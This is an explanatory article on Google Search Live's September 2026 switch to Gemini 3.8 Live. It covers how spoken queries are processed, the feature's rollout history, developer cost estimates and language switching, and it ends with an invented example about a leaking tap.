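# Google Search Live's switch to Gemini 3.8 Live in September 2026

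## What Search Live is and how a spoken search works

Search Live is the part of Google Search that lets people have a spoken conversation with the search engine and, if they want, show it things through a phone camera. On 15 September 2026, Google switched it from one AI voice model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, to a newer one, Gemini 3.8 Live (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 3.8 Live*). Eleven weeks later, on 2 December, Google announced that Gemini 4 Live was already running the feature (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Live Now Uses Gemini 4*).

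Gemini is Google's family of AI models. Those with "Live" in their names take in a continuous stream of speech and reply in speech fast enough for conversation. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) presented two of them. Google put the cheaper one, Gemini 3.8 Live, into Search Live.

### What a user does

A user opens the Google app on an Android phone or iPhone, taps an icon marked Live under the search bar, and asks a question aloud. *Search Live* (Ma, 2025), Google's launch post for the feature, gives the example of a traveller who wants to keep a linen dress from wrinkling in a suitcase. An artificial voice answers, and web links appear on the screen. The traveller can then ask what to do "if it still wrinkles" without mentioning the dress again.

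Users can also start Search Live from Google Lens, the company's tool for searching with a camera. Someone already pointing Lens at an object can tap Live at the bottom of the screen and start talking with the camera on, according to Google's *5 ways to get real-time help by going Live with Search*. In the Google app, the user turns the camera on with a Video button. The camera helps most when the user doesn't know what an object is called.

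The March 2026 version of Google's help page *Have a real-time conversation with Live in Search* describes the rest of the controls. The user can mute the microphone, interrupt an answer, or keep talking after leaving the app. The camera switches off when the user leaves the app or the screen locks, and stays off until the user turns it on again. Tapping Transcript ends the spoken conversation and opens it as text, which the user can continue by typing.

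### AI Mode, Gemini Live and older voice search

That text opens in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers with generated text and web links and accepts follow-up questions. Search Live runs within AI Mode. Its conversations go into the AI Mode history, and a person who has been typing there can tap Live and continue by speaking.

Gemini Live, the voice mode of the Gemini assistant app, is a different product from Search Live, though the names are easy to confuse. PhoneArena's *Google Search is getting an upgrade* described Search Live at its launch as partly inspired by Gemini Live, and the two have often run on the same model. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live gets its 'biggest upgrade yet' with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* reported that Google was putting 3.1 Flash Live into both. In September 2026, Search Live got Gemini 3.8 Live, while Gemini Live got the stronger Gemini 3.8 Live Extended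 Thinking, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*. So a test or review of Gemini Live from that autumn is not evidence about Search Live, even though both carried a "3.8 Live" label.

In older voice search, the user tapped a microphone, software turned the speech into text, and Google ran that text as if the user had typed it, usually returning an ordinary page of results. Search Live keeps track of the conversation and answers in speech.

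### One question, from microphone to answer

Google has said that Search Live uses a custom version of Gemini, feeds sound directly into the model, draws on a web search for its answers, and shows links on the screen. The finer details here come from Google's documentation for the Live API, which outside developers use to build voice applications on Gemini models. Search Live probably works in much the same way, but Ma's post describes its model as "custom", so Google may have set it up differently from what it offers developers.

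The details below describe applications built on the Live API, and applying them to Search Live is an inference. Starting a conversation opens a connection that stays open throughout. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* specifies that the application sends sound to Google at 16,000 samples a second and receives speech back at 24,000. The camera feed is sent as one still image per second, so a quick movement could fall between two frames and not reach the model.

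People pause in the middle of sentences, so software can't treat every silence as the end of a question. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* explains the usual solution, voice activity detection. Google's server detects when speech begins and includes a little of the sound from just before that moment, so the first syllable isn't cut off. It then waits for a silence of a set length, by default about 800 milliseconds, which developers can change. If the wait were only 100 or 200 milliseconds, a traveller who hesitated after "linen dress" would have the question split in two, and the model would receive each part without the context of the other. A wait of two seconds or more would delay every reply. Google recommends 500 to 800 milliseconds. The guide also describes a hybrid arrangement in which the application detects the end of speech itself and signals the server, which then skips its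 silence wait. It is unclear which arrangement Search Live uses.

**Interpreting the speech.** Google's *You can now have more fluid and expressive conversations* credits Search Live's more expressive voice to a native audio model, which takes in and produces sound directly. In the Live API, native audio models choose the language of their replies, and developers cannot set it with a language code. The API can also transcribe the user's speech at the same time, but this is optional. Android Authority reported in August 2026 that Google was also bringing Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a separate speech-to-text model, to Search Live. It would probably produce the written transcript, though this is a guess.

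**Searching the web.** Ma's post confirms that Search Live uses what Google calls query fan-out, running several related searches for one question. For the dress, those might cover folding methods, packing materials and ways to remove creases on arrival. Ma says the technique finds a wider range of links to show, but is less clear about how the results are used in the spoken answer.

Search Live probably uses the mechanism described in Google's *Tool use with Live API*, which lists Google Search as a tool that a model can use during a live conversation. The model sends a request, known as a tool call, and uses the result. Developers can connect other systems in the same way by writing their own functions. A blocking function call halts the conversation until the result arrives. A non-blocking call runs in the background, and the developer chooses whether the model interrupts its speech to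 report the result, finishes speaking first, or keeps the information for later. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live supported only blocking calls, while 3.8 Live runs calls in the background by default. Google documents this difference for functions that developers write. Search Live's own web search would plausibly benefit in the same way, though this is not certain.

The model bases its spoken answer on the retrieved pages, a practice known as grounding. In AI Mode, Google sometimes shows web links instead of an answer when its confidence in the answer is too low. It is less clear how that would work in a spoken exchange, since a list of links is little help to someone busy with a task such as packing a suitcase.

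The model returns audio in small chunks, so an application can start playing the answer to the traveller before the model has finished generating it. Native audio models in the Live API reply only in audio, and developers who want text must request a transcription. If Search Live works the same way, the text that a user later reads in AI Mode is a transcript of the spoken answer.

The traveller might want to interrupt the answer, for example if it starts with garment bags and they don't own one. The March 2026 help page tells users to tap a button called Wave to interrupt. The Live API also lets users interrupt by talking over the reply. When it detects new speech, the server stops generating, discards the unfinished part and cancels any pending function calls. The session history keeps only what the server had already sent, which may include a second or two of sound that the phone had received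 but not yet played. If the user then asks "what was that last thing?", the model could take the question to refer to words the user never heard.

### Native audio and the chained design

Voice assistants have traditionally worked in three steps. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Google has offered developers more than one design. An earlier edition of its *Tool use with Live API* listed "cascade" models, in which at least part of the exchange passes through text, separately from native audio models. Search Live began without native audio. A later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, brought it to the feature "for the first time", according to a Google announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Gemini Release Notes*.

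Each stage adds delay. The recogniser often can't finalise its text until the sentence ends, because later words change the likely reading of earlier ones. The language model then takes time to produce its first words. The synthesiser needs more than one of those words before it can start, since the right intonation for the beginning of a sentence depends on what follows. Engineers can overlap these stages, so the total delay is less than the sum of the individual delays, but every handover still adds some.

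A native audio model removes the handovers, but it doesn't shorten the silence the system waits for at the end of a question or the time a web search takes. In a search product, those delays can be a large share of the total response time.

The other difference is that text leaves out information carried by the voice. "You pack it damp" can be an instruction or an astonished question, depending on the speaker's intonation. A recogniser may add a question mark, but it will not normally pass on that the speaker sounds rushed, stressed one word, or trailed off in doubt. If it writes "linen" as "lemon", the language model also has no audio from which to correct the error. A model has to process the sound itself to recognise pitch and pace, or to separate speech from traffic or a television. In the announcement that 9to5Google covered, Google said that 3.1 Flash Live was better at both than its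 predecessor.

Spoken answers are useful too. According to Google's post on the native audio update, Search can now answer at a particular speed, which helps somebody following repair instructions with both hands full.

A product doesn't necessarily act on tone just because its model can register it. In the Live API, adapting replies to the speaker's tone is a separate feature called affective dialog, which developers have to switch on, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* lists it as unsupported for that model. The chain also has advantages for search, because engineers can inspect its text when an answer goes wrong and replace one part without changing the others. Native audio still requires some text, since a web search needs words to look up. At some point "how do I stop this getting creased" has to become a written query, and the tone of voice is lost there too.

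### Why longer reasoning conflicts with a quick reply

A language model generates its output piece by piece, and each piece takes time. When a model reasons before answering, it generates extra output that the user never hears, in which it works through parts of the problem or checks a first idea. This tends to help with questions that take several steps, but it also delays the start of the spoken reply.

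A delay matters little in a typed exchange, since a person can look at a progress indicator for ten seconds without much annoyance. In conversation, people answer each other within a fraction of a second, and a long silence suggests confusion or a dropped connection. Users may start repeating the question, which the system then has to treat as an interruption. In *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, written for Google, Schaeff claims that every millisecond of delay takes something away from the natural flow. This is a promotional exaggeration, since the default silence wait alone lasts 800 milliseconds, but delay does make a conversation less natural.

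Google's models balance reasoning against speed in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live used "minimal" reasoning by default, which Google says keeps delay as low as possible. Gemini 3.8 Live reasons as it replies, and developers can't adjust how much. Extended Thinking reasons in the background at a low, medium or high setting, and can continue reasoning after it finishes a stretch of speech.

Talking while reasoning hides the delay, but the model may say something it later has to correct. It might tell the traveller to steam the dress before its reasoning, or a late search result, turns up a warning about that fabric. It would then have to correct itself out loud, whereas software that answers on a screen can revise a draft before anyone reads it. To avoid this, the model can open with something safe but uninformative while it finishes reasoning and searching.

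Faster models reduce the conflict but don't end it. Gemini 4 Live takes 0.39 seconds from the end of the user's speech to the first sound of its reply, according to Google figures in McNeal (2026), *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*. Google says this is more than three times faster than 3.8 Live, which implies at least 1.2 seconds for the older model. But 0.39 seconds is less than half of the default silence wait in the developer guide for 3.8 Live, so either Google started timing after that wait or the test used a shorter one. If Google started timing after the wait, users wait noticeably longer than 0.39 seconds. Even Gemini 4 Live has an optional high thinking level for requests that take several steps. Developers can choose it for their own applications, but in Search Live, Google makes the choice for the user.

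## Search Live from its first tests to August 2026

Google announced Search Live as a camera feature in May 2025 at I/O, its annual developer conference. Engadget's *Google Search Live will let you ask questions* (2025) gave the example of a user who points a phone at a difficult maths problem and discusses it with the search engine. The technology came from Project Astra, Google's research project on assistants that respond to live video and sound.

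On 18 June 2025, Google released the first public version of Search Live to people in the US who had enrolled in the AI Mode experiment in Labs, its programme for trying out unfinished Search features. This version took voice input only, and Ma promised the camera "in the coming months". It included a transcript, saved history and the option to keep talking while using another app.

Camera input followed about six weeks later, on 29 July, going by the date of Android Authority's *Google Search is becoming smarter with these AI Mode improvements* (2025). Users reached it through Google Lens. According to Google's *New ways to learn and explore with AI Mode in Search*, the live feed shows the model objects in motion and from different angles. Someone asking about a broken hinge could therefore show it opening and closing while describing the problem. Camera input was still available only to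 Labs users in the US.

Search Live had its first US release by 18 June, the date of Ma's post. *Google's Search Live comes to India, AI Mode gets more languages* (Singh, 2025) and *Google Search Live No Longer Requires Labs Opt-In Within US* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2025) both put that release in July. They probably give the date of the second release, which added the camera. Singh was describing a feature that works through the camera, and Search Engine Roundtable's sentence about July closely follows the wording of Google's camera announcement.

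### Open release in the US, then India

On 24 September 2025, Google dropped the Labs requirement for English speakers in the US. Android Authority's *Google Search Live is out of beta* (2025) confirms the date. The release offered voice and camera together. 9to5Google described a full-screen display with a waveform that arched while the user talked and dipped while Google replied.

This release mainly changed who could use the feature, since Google announced no new model with it. The uses Google suggested relied heavily on the camera. A user could ask which cable goes where on a home theatre system without typing the make and model of the television, or show Search several board games at once and ask which would suit the group. In the most ambitious example, Search would follow a school chemistry experiment as it happened and explain the reaction. Google gave no figures on how often Search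 Live answered such questions correctly.

On 8 October, India became the first country outside the US to get Search Live. Google said in *Supercharging Search for India* that it chose India because Indians were its largest user base for both voice and visual search. Search Live started there in English and Hindi, with voice and camera, and reached more people over the following weeks.

The same announcement added seven languages to AI Mode in India (Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu) but none of them to Search Live. A Tamil speaker could soon type questions to AI Mode in Tamil, but couldn't talk to Search Live in it. Google's search systems could evidently handle these languages in writing, so presumably the speech quality wasn't good enough.

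That gap lasted more than five months. In early March 2026, Google's help page still listed only English in the US, and English and Hindi in India.

### Native audio in December 2025

The first large technical change that Google disclosed came on 12 December 2025, when it released an updated version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio and began putting it into Search Live, Gemini Live and its developer tools. Xu and Sainath wrote in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* that the update brought "the naturalness of native audio to Search Live for the first time".

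So Search Live probably used some form of the chained design for its first six months, with a separate system reading the answers aloud.

Xu and Sainath listed three improvements in the model, of which the most important for a search engine is in tool calls. They wrote that the model had become better at recognising when it needed fresh information during a conversation, and at using that information in its spoken reply. A voice model that fails to search when it should will answer from its training data, which may be months or years old, and the listener has no easy way to notice.

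Their evidence was a score of 71.5% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, a test of tool calls that depend on one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports that the September 2025 version scored 66.0%. That document is the model card for the next model in the line, a short summary by the developer of the model's design, test results and limits. The gain is modest, and the test has little to do with web search. Its tasks involve booking travel, and Google made the audio version by turning written prompts into speech.

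Second, the model followed developers' instructions 90% of the time, up from 84%. Google is the developer of Search Live, so this figure is relevant to how reliably the model follows the company's rules for the feature. Third, the model got better at using what a person had said earlier in the conversation, which matters for follow-up questions.

In *Google Search Live Gets a Gemini Audio Upgrade for Smoother Replies*, Ticong (2025) promised faster conversations, but Xu and Sainath made no such claim and gave no timings.

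Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Live Gets Conversational Language Upgrade With Gemini* (2025) reported that the update reached all Search Live users in the US over about a week. It is unclear when Indian users got it.

Spoken search was still a generation behind typed search. In the same month, Google was making Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode, according to its post *The latest AI news we announced in December* (2025). Someone who ended a spoken conversation and continued by typing would probably have moved from a Gemini 2.5 model to a Gemini 3 model, with no other sign that the model had changed.

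### Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026

Google narrowed that difference on 26 March 2026, when it replaced the December model with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. The new voice model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's model card. It accepts audio, images, video and text, and returns audio and text.

Google said the model responded with less delay, handled background noise better, recognized pitch and pace better, and supported more than 90 languages. These claims are about the model in general, and not all of them apply equally well to Search Live.

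Noise is the most straightforward case. According to Schaeff, developers' applications completed more tasks in noisy places because the model was better at filtering out traffic and television, picking out the speech that mattered and calling the right tool. The same ability should help in Search Live, whose users are often in a kitchen, a garage or a street. If the model mistakes a line from the television for part of the question, it may search for the wrong thing.

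The claim about pitch and pace is harder to apply to Search Live, because Wu and Ding (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, made it about Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a Google product for companies that run customer service lines. They added that the model adjusts better when a caller sounds frustrated or confused. For Search Live, they promised only "more helpful and natural responses". Google has not documented whether Search Live slowed down or rephrased its answers for puzzled users.

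Wu and Ding said that Gemini Live would respond faster and follow a conversation for twice as long, but they made neither promise about Search Live. Android Authority's *Search Live with Gemini's latest model tries to keep up* reported faster replies for both products. That is probably right, since Schaeff described lower delay as a property of the model itself, though an added web search could hide much of the gain.

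Gemini Live's longer memory is less likely to have carried over to Search Live. Google lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for the new model, and Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists the same limit for the old one. Tokens are the small units into which a model divides text and sound, and the limit sets how much of a conversation it can consider at once. If the limit stayed the same, Gemini Live's improvement must have come from something else, perhaps how Google configured the app or better use of the same space. Search Live could have received the new model without that improvement.

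### From two countries to more than 200

In the same week, Google opened Search Live in every language and place where AI Mode was available, a total of more than 200 countries and territories. Google's *Search Live is expanding globally* credited the expansion to the new model, which it called "inherently multilingual". Users in all of these places could use both voice and camera.

To add Portuguese to the older chained design, engineers need a recogniser for Portuguese speech and a synthesiser that can pronounce the language well. They have to test the two together across accents, then repeat the work for each new language. A single model trained on speech in many languages replaces both components. It can also detect which language the user is speaking, so they don't have to choose one first and can switch halfway through.

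Google also had the rest of the product in place. AI Mode could search the web and write answers in all these languages, and people had the Google app on their phones. Once one model could listen and talk in the languages AI Mode supported, Google did not need to launch country by country. In India, where Search Live had trailed AI Mode since October, the expansion added more Indian languages, as IANS's *Google expands Search Live globally, now available in additional Indian languages* reported.

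This can't be the whole explanation, because the previous model was multilingual too. In December, Xu and Sainath had announced speech translation in more than 70 languages, built partly on Gemini's native audio. They also quoted a customer, the co-founder of the voice software company Newo.ai, praising Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio for switching languages mid-conversation. Google still limited Search Live to English and Hindi for as long as it used that model.

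Something besides the basic ability to speak other languages must have changed by March. Perhaps the quality in less common languages had become good enough, or Google had needed time for testing, legal checks or securing enough computing capacity. Google's announcements don't show which of these explanations applies.

They also give no results by language. Schaeff's figure of more than 90 languages counts those the model supports, and a model can support a language but interpret it much less accurately than English. The global release therefore showed that people could speak to Search in their own language, but not how well it worked for, say, a Telugu speaker with a strong regional accent.

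### The uncertain role of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe

On 26 August 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a model that turns speech into text. Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026) reported that it was rolling out to everyone in Search Live, Gemini Live, Docs, Keep, Gmail, the Gemini app and Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Engadget's *Google says its latest Gemini transcription model can turn your ramblings* (2026) gave nearly the same list, including Search Live.

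Google's announcement, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, lists the model's destinations as the Gemini app on Mac computers, the Rambler dictation feature on Android, two tools for software developers and, later, the Chrome browser. It does not include Search Live. 9to5Google's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which powers Gboard Rambler* also lists those destinations. Google's monthly summary, *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026), presents Transcribe mainly as a tool for developers.

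The discrepancy most likely comes from a press briefing that Google partly withdrew. According to The Verge's *Google's new AI transcription edits out your 'ums' and 'ahs'*, Google had told reporters about two more models: Gemini 3.5 Live, which would handle interruptions, languages and live video better, and Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental, which would describe its progress aloud while it reasoned about harder tasks. After the article appeared, Google told The Verge that it was launching only Transcribe that day.

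Android Authority and Engadget both removed material about unannounced products from their articles. The August list of destinations may have belonged to the withdrawn voice models and been left in by mistake. Google's September release supports this reading, because it put the new 3.8 voice models into Search Live, Gemini Live, Gmail and Keep, all of which were on the list. This is still an inference, and Google may have added Transcribe to Search Live without listing it, but the evidence that it did is weak.

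If Transcribe did run there, it did not speak the answers, because it outputs only text, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026). It could have written down the user's side of the conversation for the transcript, or prepared a spoken question for use as a web search. Google designed it to drop "ums" and apply corrections that people make as they talk, so a request for trains on "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" would come out as a request for Wednesday.

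That makes a transcript easier to read and a search query cleaner, but the transcript is no longer a word-for-word record. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured an average word error rate of 4.0% on live speech, or about one mistake in every 25 words. Google DeepMind also warns that the model can hallucinate, so a transcript could include words that nobody said.

### What users had in early September 2026

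Just before the switch to Gemini 3.8 Live, Search Live used Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and was available on Android phones and iPhones in more than 200 countries and territories. Users could speak to it, show it things through the camera, follow on-screen links and reread the conversation later. All of the model's speech carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets software identify generated audio.

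The early March version of the help page restricted Search Live to people aged 18 and over. That version predates the global expansion, so the age limit may have changed by September. To return to an old conversation, users had to let Google save their activity through the Web & App Activity setting. They could delete transcripts one at a time or all together, though deleted searches could remain visible elsewhere in the account for up to a day. Feedback sent to Google included the conversation's transcript and search results.

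Conversations could continue while the user was in another app or the phone was locked, but on Android the user had to turn on "Continue in background" and allow notifications for Search Live. If "Continue in background" was off, the conversation ended as soon as the user left the app or locked the screen.

The model was reasonably quick at its lowest reasoning setting, where Artificial Analysis measured a response time of 0.96 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet*. Web searches could add to the response time, especially if they halted the conversation, as developers' function calls did on this model.

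## The switch of 15 September 2026 and what changed for users

Google announced Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking at 1 pm New York time on 15 September 2026. Ouyang and Jaganathan called them Google's "most advanced live dialogue models yet". Less than an hour later, Schwartz reported that 3.8 Live was available to everyone in Search Live.

Users probably didn't have to install anything. The model runs on Google's servers and the phone only exchanges sound and pictures with it, so Google can replace the model without updating the app. Even so, the native audio update of December 2025 took about a week to reach every US user, whereas this switch was announced and fully released on the same day.

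In a post on X that Schwartz reproduced, Rajan Patel, vice president of engineering for Search and a co-founder of Google Lens, promised users more helpful answers with web links, the ability to switch languages during a conversation, and "more natural, free-flowing interactions". The post included a demonstration video but no measurements.

### Which product got which model

Google said it built 3.8 Live for scale and low cost. It put the stronger model, Extended Thinking, in the Gemini assistant and some of its office software.

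| Product | Model | Access at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Search Live | Gemini 3.8 Live | Everyone who had Search Live |
| Gemini Live, Gmail, Keep and Docs | Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Subscription terms differed |
| Gemini API and Google AI Studio, for developers | Both | General release |
| Gemini Enterprise, for companies | Both | Private preview |

Google gives developers similar advice. It describes 3.8 Live as the "default option for most low-latency voice agent experiences", according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026), a guide to the cost of running voice software. Google calls Extended Thinking a "high-reasoning" model.

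The cheaper model makes sense for most spoken searches. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg needs a quick search and a short answer, and extra reasoning would add little. A request in Gmail might need more reasoning, for example to find three messages, compare the dates in them and work out which meeting has to move.

But some searches are hard too. A person comparing phone contracts with different discounts and cancellation fees aloud might get a better answer from Extended Thinking, but can't choose it in Search Live.

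The two models resemble Gemini 3.5 Live and Gemini 3.5 Live Experimental, both of which Google withdrew from its press briefing in August. Google may have released the same models three weeks later under a new version number, though it hasn't confirmed this.

Gemini 3.8 Live went straight to general release for developers in September, whereas Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had carried a "preview" label in the Gemini API. Google had therefore run Search Live worldwide for nearly six months on a model it still labelled a preview for developers. The label may matter little for Search Live, since it uses a custom version.

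### What a five-minute conversation costs

Google doesn't publish what it spends on a Search Live conversation. Its prices for outside developers give a rough idea of the scale, but they may be well above or below Google's own costs.

In March 2026, Google charged developers using Gemini 3.1 Flash Live $3.00 per million tokens of incoming audio and $12.00 per million tokens of outgoing audio, which it also listed as $0.005 and $0.018 a minute. The two sets of prices agree if a second of audio counts as 25 tokens, the rate Google gives for its speech translation model.

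In a five-minute conversation where the user and the model each speak half the time, the user's speech costs 1.25 cents and the model's replies cost 4.5 cents at the per-minute prices. The total is 5.75 cents.

The real bill is probably higher, because Google charges for everything in the model's context, meaning all the material it can use, each time it replies. That includes the earlier conversation, which the model needs to understand each new question. In *Pricing of Speech to Speech live model*, a post on Google's developer forum, a team building a product on 3.1 Flash Live asked whether the per-minute price already included this repeated processing. Digital Matters treats it as an extra charge.

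If a five-minute conversation consists of ten exchanges, each with a 15-second question and a 15-second reply, every question and every reply takes 375 tokens. The model processes 375 tokens before the first reply. Before the second, it processes the whole first exchange and the new question, or 1,125 tokens. Before the tenth, it processes 7,125. Input for all ten replies totals 37,500 tokens, which cost 11.25 cents at the input price. The replies cost another 4.5 cents, so the conversation costs about 16 cents.

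Digital Matters used the published rates for 3.8 Live to calculate that a five-minute call costs about 17 cents and a ten-minute call about 57 cents. The same calculation with the older model's prices gives 54 cents for ten minutes. This suggests that Google charges about the same for both models, although Digital Matters may have assumed a different pattern of questions and replies. Doubling the length of the call more than triples the cost because the model has to process a longer history for each later reply.

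The camera is one of two other costs that Search Live has and a plain voice call doesn't. Google listed images and video at $0.002 a minute for 3.1 Flash Live, or a cent for five minutes. If Google charges again for the earlier images at each reply, the camera adds roughly 5 cents.

Web searches could cost more than the speech. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists a charge of $14 per thousand searches for Gemini 4 models, after 5,000 free searches each month. All models from Gemini 3 onwards share that free allowance, so 3.8 Live probably has the same charge. One question can lead to several searches, and the developer pays for each. If each of the ten questions led to three searches, the searches would cost 42 cents, more than twice as much as the speech. Google doesn't pay itself this price, but it still has to run the searches.

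A million five-minute conversations a day, at 17 cents each, would cost an outside developer $170,000 a day, not counting the cost of searches. Google hasn't said how many conversations Search Live handles, but at the scale of Google Search, even a small saving on each one would be a good reason to choose the cheaper model.

Developers can limit the growing cost by discarding older parts of a conversation. The team on Google's forum had set its software to do this at 25,000 tokens and keep about 8,000. With audio alone, this would happen after nearly 17 minutes of speech and leave only about the last five minutes, so someone halfway through a repair might have to explain the original fault again.

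It is unclear whether Search Live discards old material in this way. The switch didn't raise the model's input limit. Google lists 131,072 tokens for 3.1 Flash Live, and Digital Matters gives the same figure for 3.8 Live. That is enough for about 87 minutes of audio without pictures, far longer than most people would spend talking to Search Live.

### More helpful answers with web links

Search Live had shown web links since its first public version in June 2025, so the links in Patel's first promise weren't new. The promised improvement would have to be in the spoken answers or the choice of links. Patel gave no example of a question that the new model handled better.

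The most relevant change Google has documented is that 3.8 Live now calls tools in the background, so it can keep talking while it waits for a result. *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe* (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026) lists this first among the new models' abilities.

In a spoken search, the model might say "let me check that" while the search runs. Wheatley (2026), in *Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning*, reported that both new models can use such phrases to acknowledge a request. The user knows at once that the question was received, and so is less likely to repeat it while waiting.

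The benefit is larger for applications such as an airline's voice assistant, which can ask about luggage while another system looks for a flight. A search engine often has nothing useful to add until the results arrive, because the results are what the user asked for. Saying "Let me check that" fills the silence but doesn't make the answer arrive any sooner.

Background calls help more when a question has several parts. If someone asks what a heat pump is and what one costs in their area, the model could explain the device from its training while it looks up local prices. When every search stops the conversation, engineers have a reason to limit searches. If the model can talk during a search, they might let it search more often, which could make its answers more useful.

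Patel didn't mention background calls, so it is an inference that Search Live uses them for its own web searches. More helpful answers also aren't necessarily more accurate, since a quick and fluent reply can still be wrong.

### Switching languages

Patel's post confirms that Search Live users can change languages mid-conversation. This was more an improvement than a new ability, since Gemini 3.1 Flash Live already supported more than 90 languages.

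According to Google's announcement, as quoted by Digital Matters, the new model "automatically detects and transitions between 97 supported languages mid-conversation". Wheatley reported that it can both understand and speak them.

In the older chained design, engineers usually set the speech recogniser to a particular language. A recogniser set to Spanish tends to turn an English sentence into similar-sounding Spanish words, and the language model then has to work from those words. A native audio model processes the sound together with the earlier conversation. If the last three questions were in Spanish, the next one probably will be too, but a clearly English sentence outweighs that evidence.

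The language of a very short reply is harder to identify. "No" is the same word in Spanish and English, and people say "OK" in dozens of languages. If a user says only "no", the model has almost no clues except the accent and the language of the conversation so far. Closely related languages, such as Hindi and Urdu, can be hard to tell apart even in longer sentences.

Developers can't set a fixed language, but they can narrow the choice with written instructions, according to Digital Matters. A helpline in Texas could tell the model to use only English and Spanish, which removes the risk of a reply in Portuguese. Search Live serves people in more than 200 countries and territories, so Google can't narrow the choice as much.

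Fortin and Schaeff also promised "accent consistency". They didn't define it, but it presumably means that the voice keeps the same accent throughout a conversation, instead of, for example, beginning an answer in Mexican Spanish and finishing it in the Spanish of Madrid.

People who mix languages every day probably gain the most. A user in Delhi might ask about a recipe in Hindi and the oven settings in English. Google promises that the model can handle a change of language during a conversation, but doesn't specify how well it handles two languages in one sentence, which is how many bilingual people talk.

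Patel didn't repeat the figure of 97 languages for Search Live. Since March, Google had offered the feature in the languages that AI Mode supports, and that list may not match the model's. It is also unclear which language Search Live uses for its web searches after a user switches languages. Spanish and English queries can return different pages, so a user who switches from Spanish to English might hear an English answer but see links to Spanish-language websites.

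### More natural conversation

Patel's vaguest promise was "more natural, free-flowing interactions". Google had said much the same about its December 2025 and March 2026 updates. Google's developer material is more specific about what 3.8 Live does differently.

One change is that Gemini 3.8 Live can stay silent when it detects that people nearby are talking to each other, an ability Google calls proactive audio. It is always on, according to Digital Matters, and developers who try to turn it off get an error. One person could ask another to pass the salt, for example, without triggering a search. The risk is that the model also fails to answer a question meant for it, especially one the user mutters while looking away from the phone.

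Interruptions, which engineers call "barge-in", are another part of natural conversation. Ganglani (2026), in *How to Build Gemini 3.8 Live Voice Agent [2026]*, a tutorial for developers, covers them along with background tool calls. To allow interruptions, the phone must keep sending the microphone's signal to Google while it plays an answer. Software must remove the sound of the answer from that signal, or the model could mistake its own voice for the user's and stop talking.

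Patel's "free-flowing" may mean that users could now talk over an answer, but the post isn't that detailed. Developers' applications could already do this, while the March help page told Search Live users to tap the Wave button.

Fortin and Schaeff say the new model is also better with codes and numbers. Their examples are confirmation codes and claim numbers, which matter mostly to companies with customer service lines. But people also read serial numbers and part numbers to a search engine, where one wrong digit can bring up the wrong product.

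Google has removed affective dialog, the setting for adapting replies to the speaker's tone, from 3.8 Live, so "natural" doesn't necessarily mean that the model responds to the user's mood. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live didn't support that setting either, so Search Live users probably lost nothing.

### The camera

Patel's list did not include the camera, which Search Live users had been able to turn on since July 2025. Google did include it in its claims about the models. Wheatley reported "near real-time visual grounding", and Fortin and Schaeff wrote that developers could base a conversation on live images.

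The images and speech go into the same context, so when a user points the phone at a plant and asks "does this need more light?", the model can connect "this" with the plant in the latest picture. If the user then turns to a second plant and asks "and this one?", the model has to combine the new picture with the earlier question. Background tool calls could help, since the model can describe the picture while a search for care instructions runs.

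At one picture per second, the "near real-time" camera input works better for still subjects, such as a plant, than for anything that moves quickly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also accepted images and video, and Google didn't publish a comparison of how the two models used the camera in Search Live. The switch may have improved camera searches, but there is less public evidence for that than for improved language switching.

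### An illustration: a leaking tap in two languages

The following conversation is invented. It assumes that Search Live works like the Live API, which Google hasn't confirmed in every detail.

A woman in Los Angeles with a leaking kitchen tap opens Google Lens, taps Live and points her phone at the sink. The tap drips once every two seconds, and each drop takes about a quarter of a second to fall 30 centimetres into the basin. At one picture per second, only about one in eight would show a drop in the air, so the model may detect that the tap is wet but not identify where the water comes from.

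She asks in Spanish why "esta llave" is dripping. In Mexico, "llave" can mean a tap, a key or a wrench. The picture and the word for dripping make the meaning clear, but the model still has to write a search query with enough context to avoid pages about wrenches.

The model answers in Spanish that it will check, and a search starts in the background. When the results arrive, it explains that a drip from the spout often comes from a worn washer or cartridge, the part that controls the flow of water.

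She interrupts in English, "No, it's coming from under the handle." "No" could be Spanish or English, but the rest is clearly English. The server stops the Spanish answer and discards what it hasn't yet sent. The Live API also cancels any other search still running, even one made as a background call.

The model should now continue in English without a clarifying question, because the earlier question and the pictures are still in its context. Water under the handle often comes from a worn rubber seal or a loose nut, so the new detail changes the likely cause and the model needs to search again. The screen may now show both Spanish and English links.

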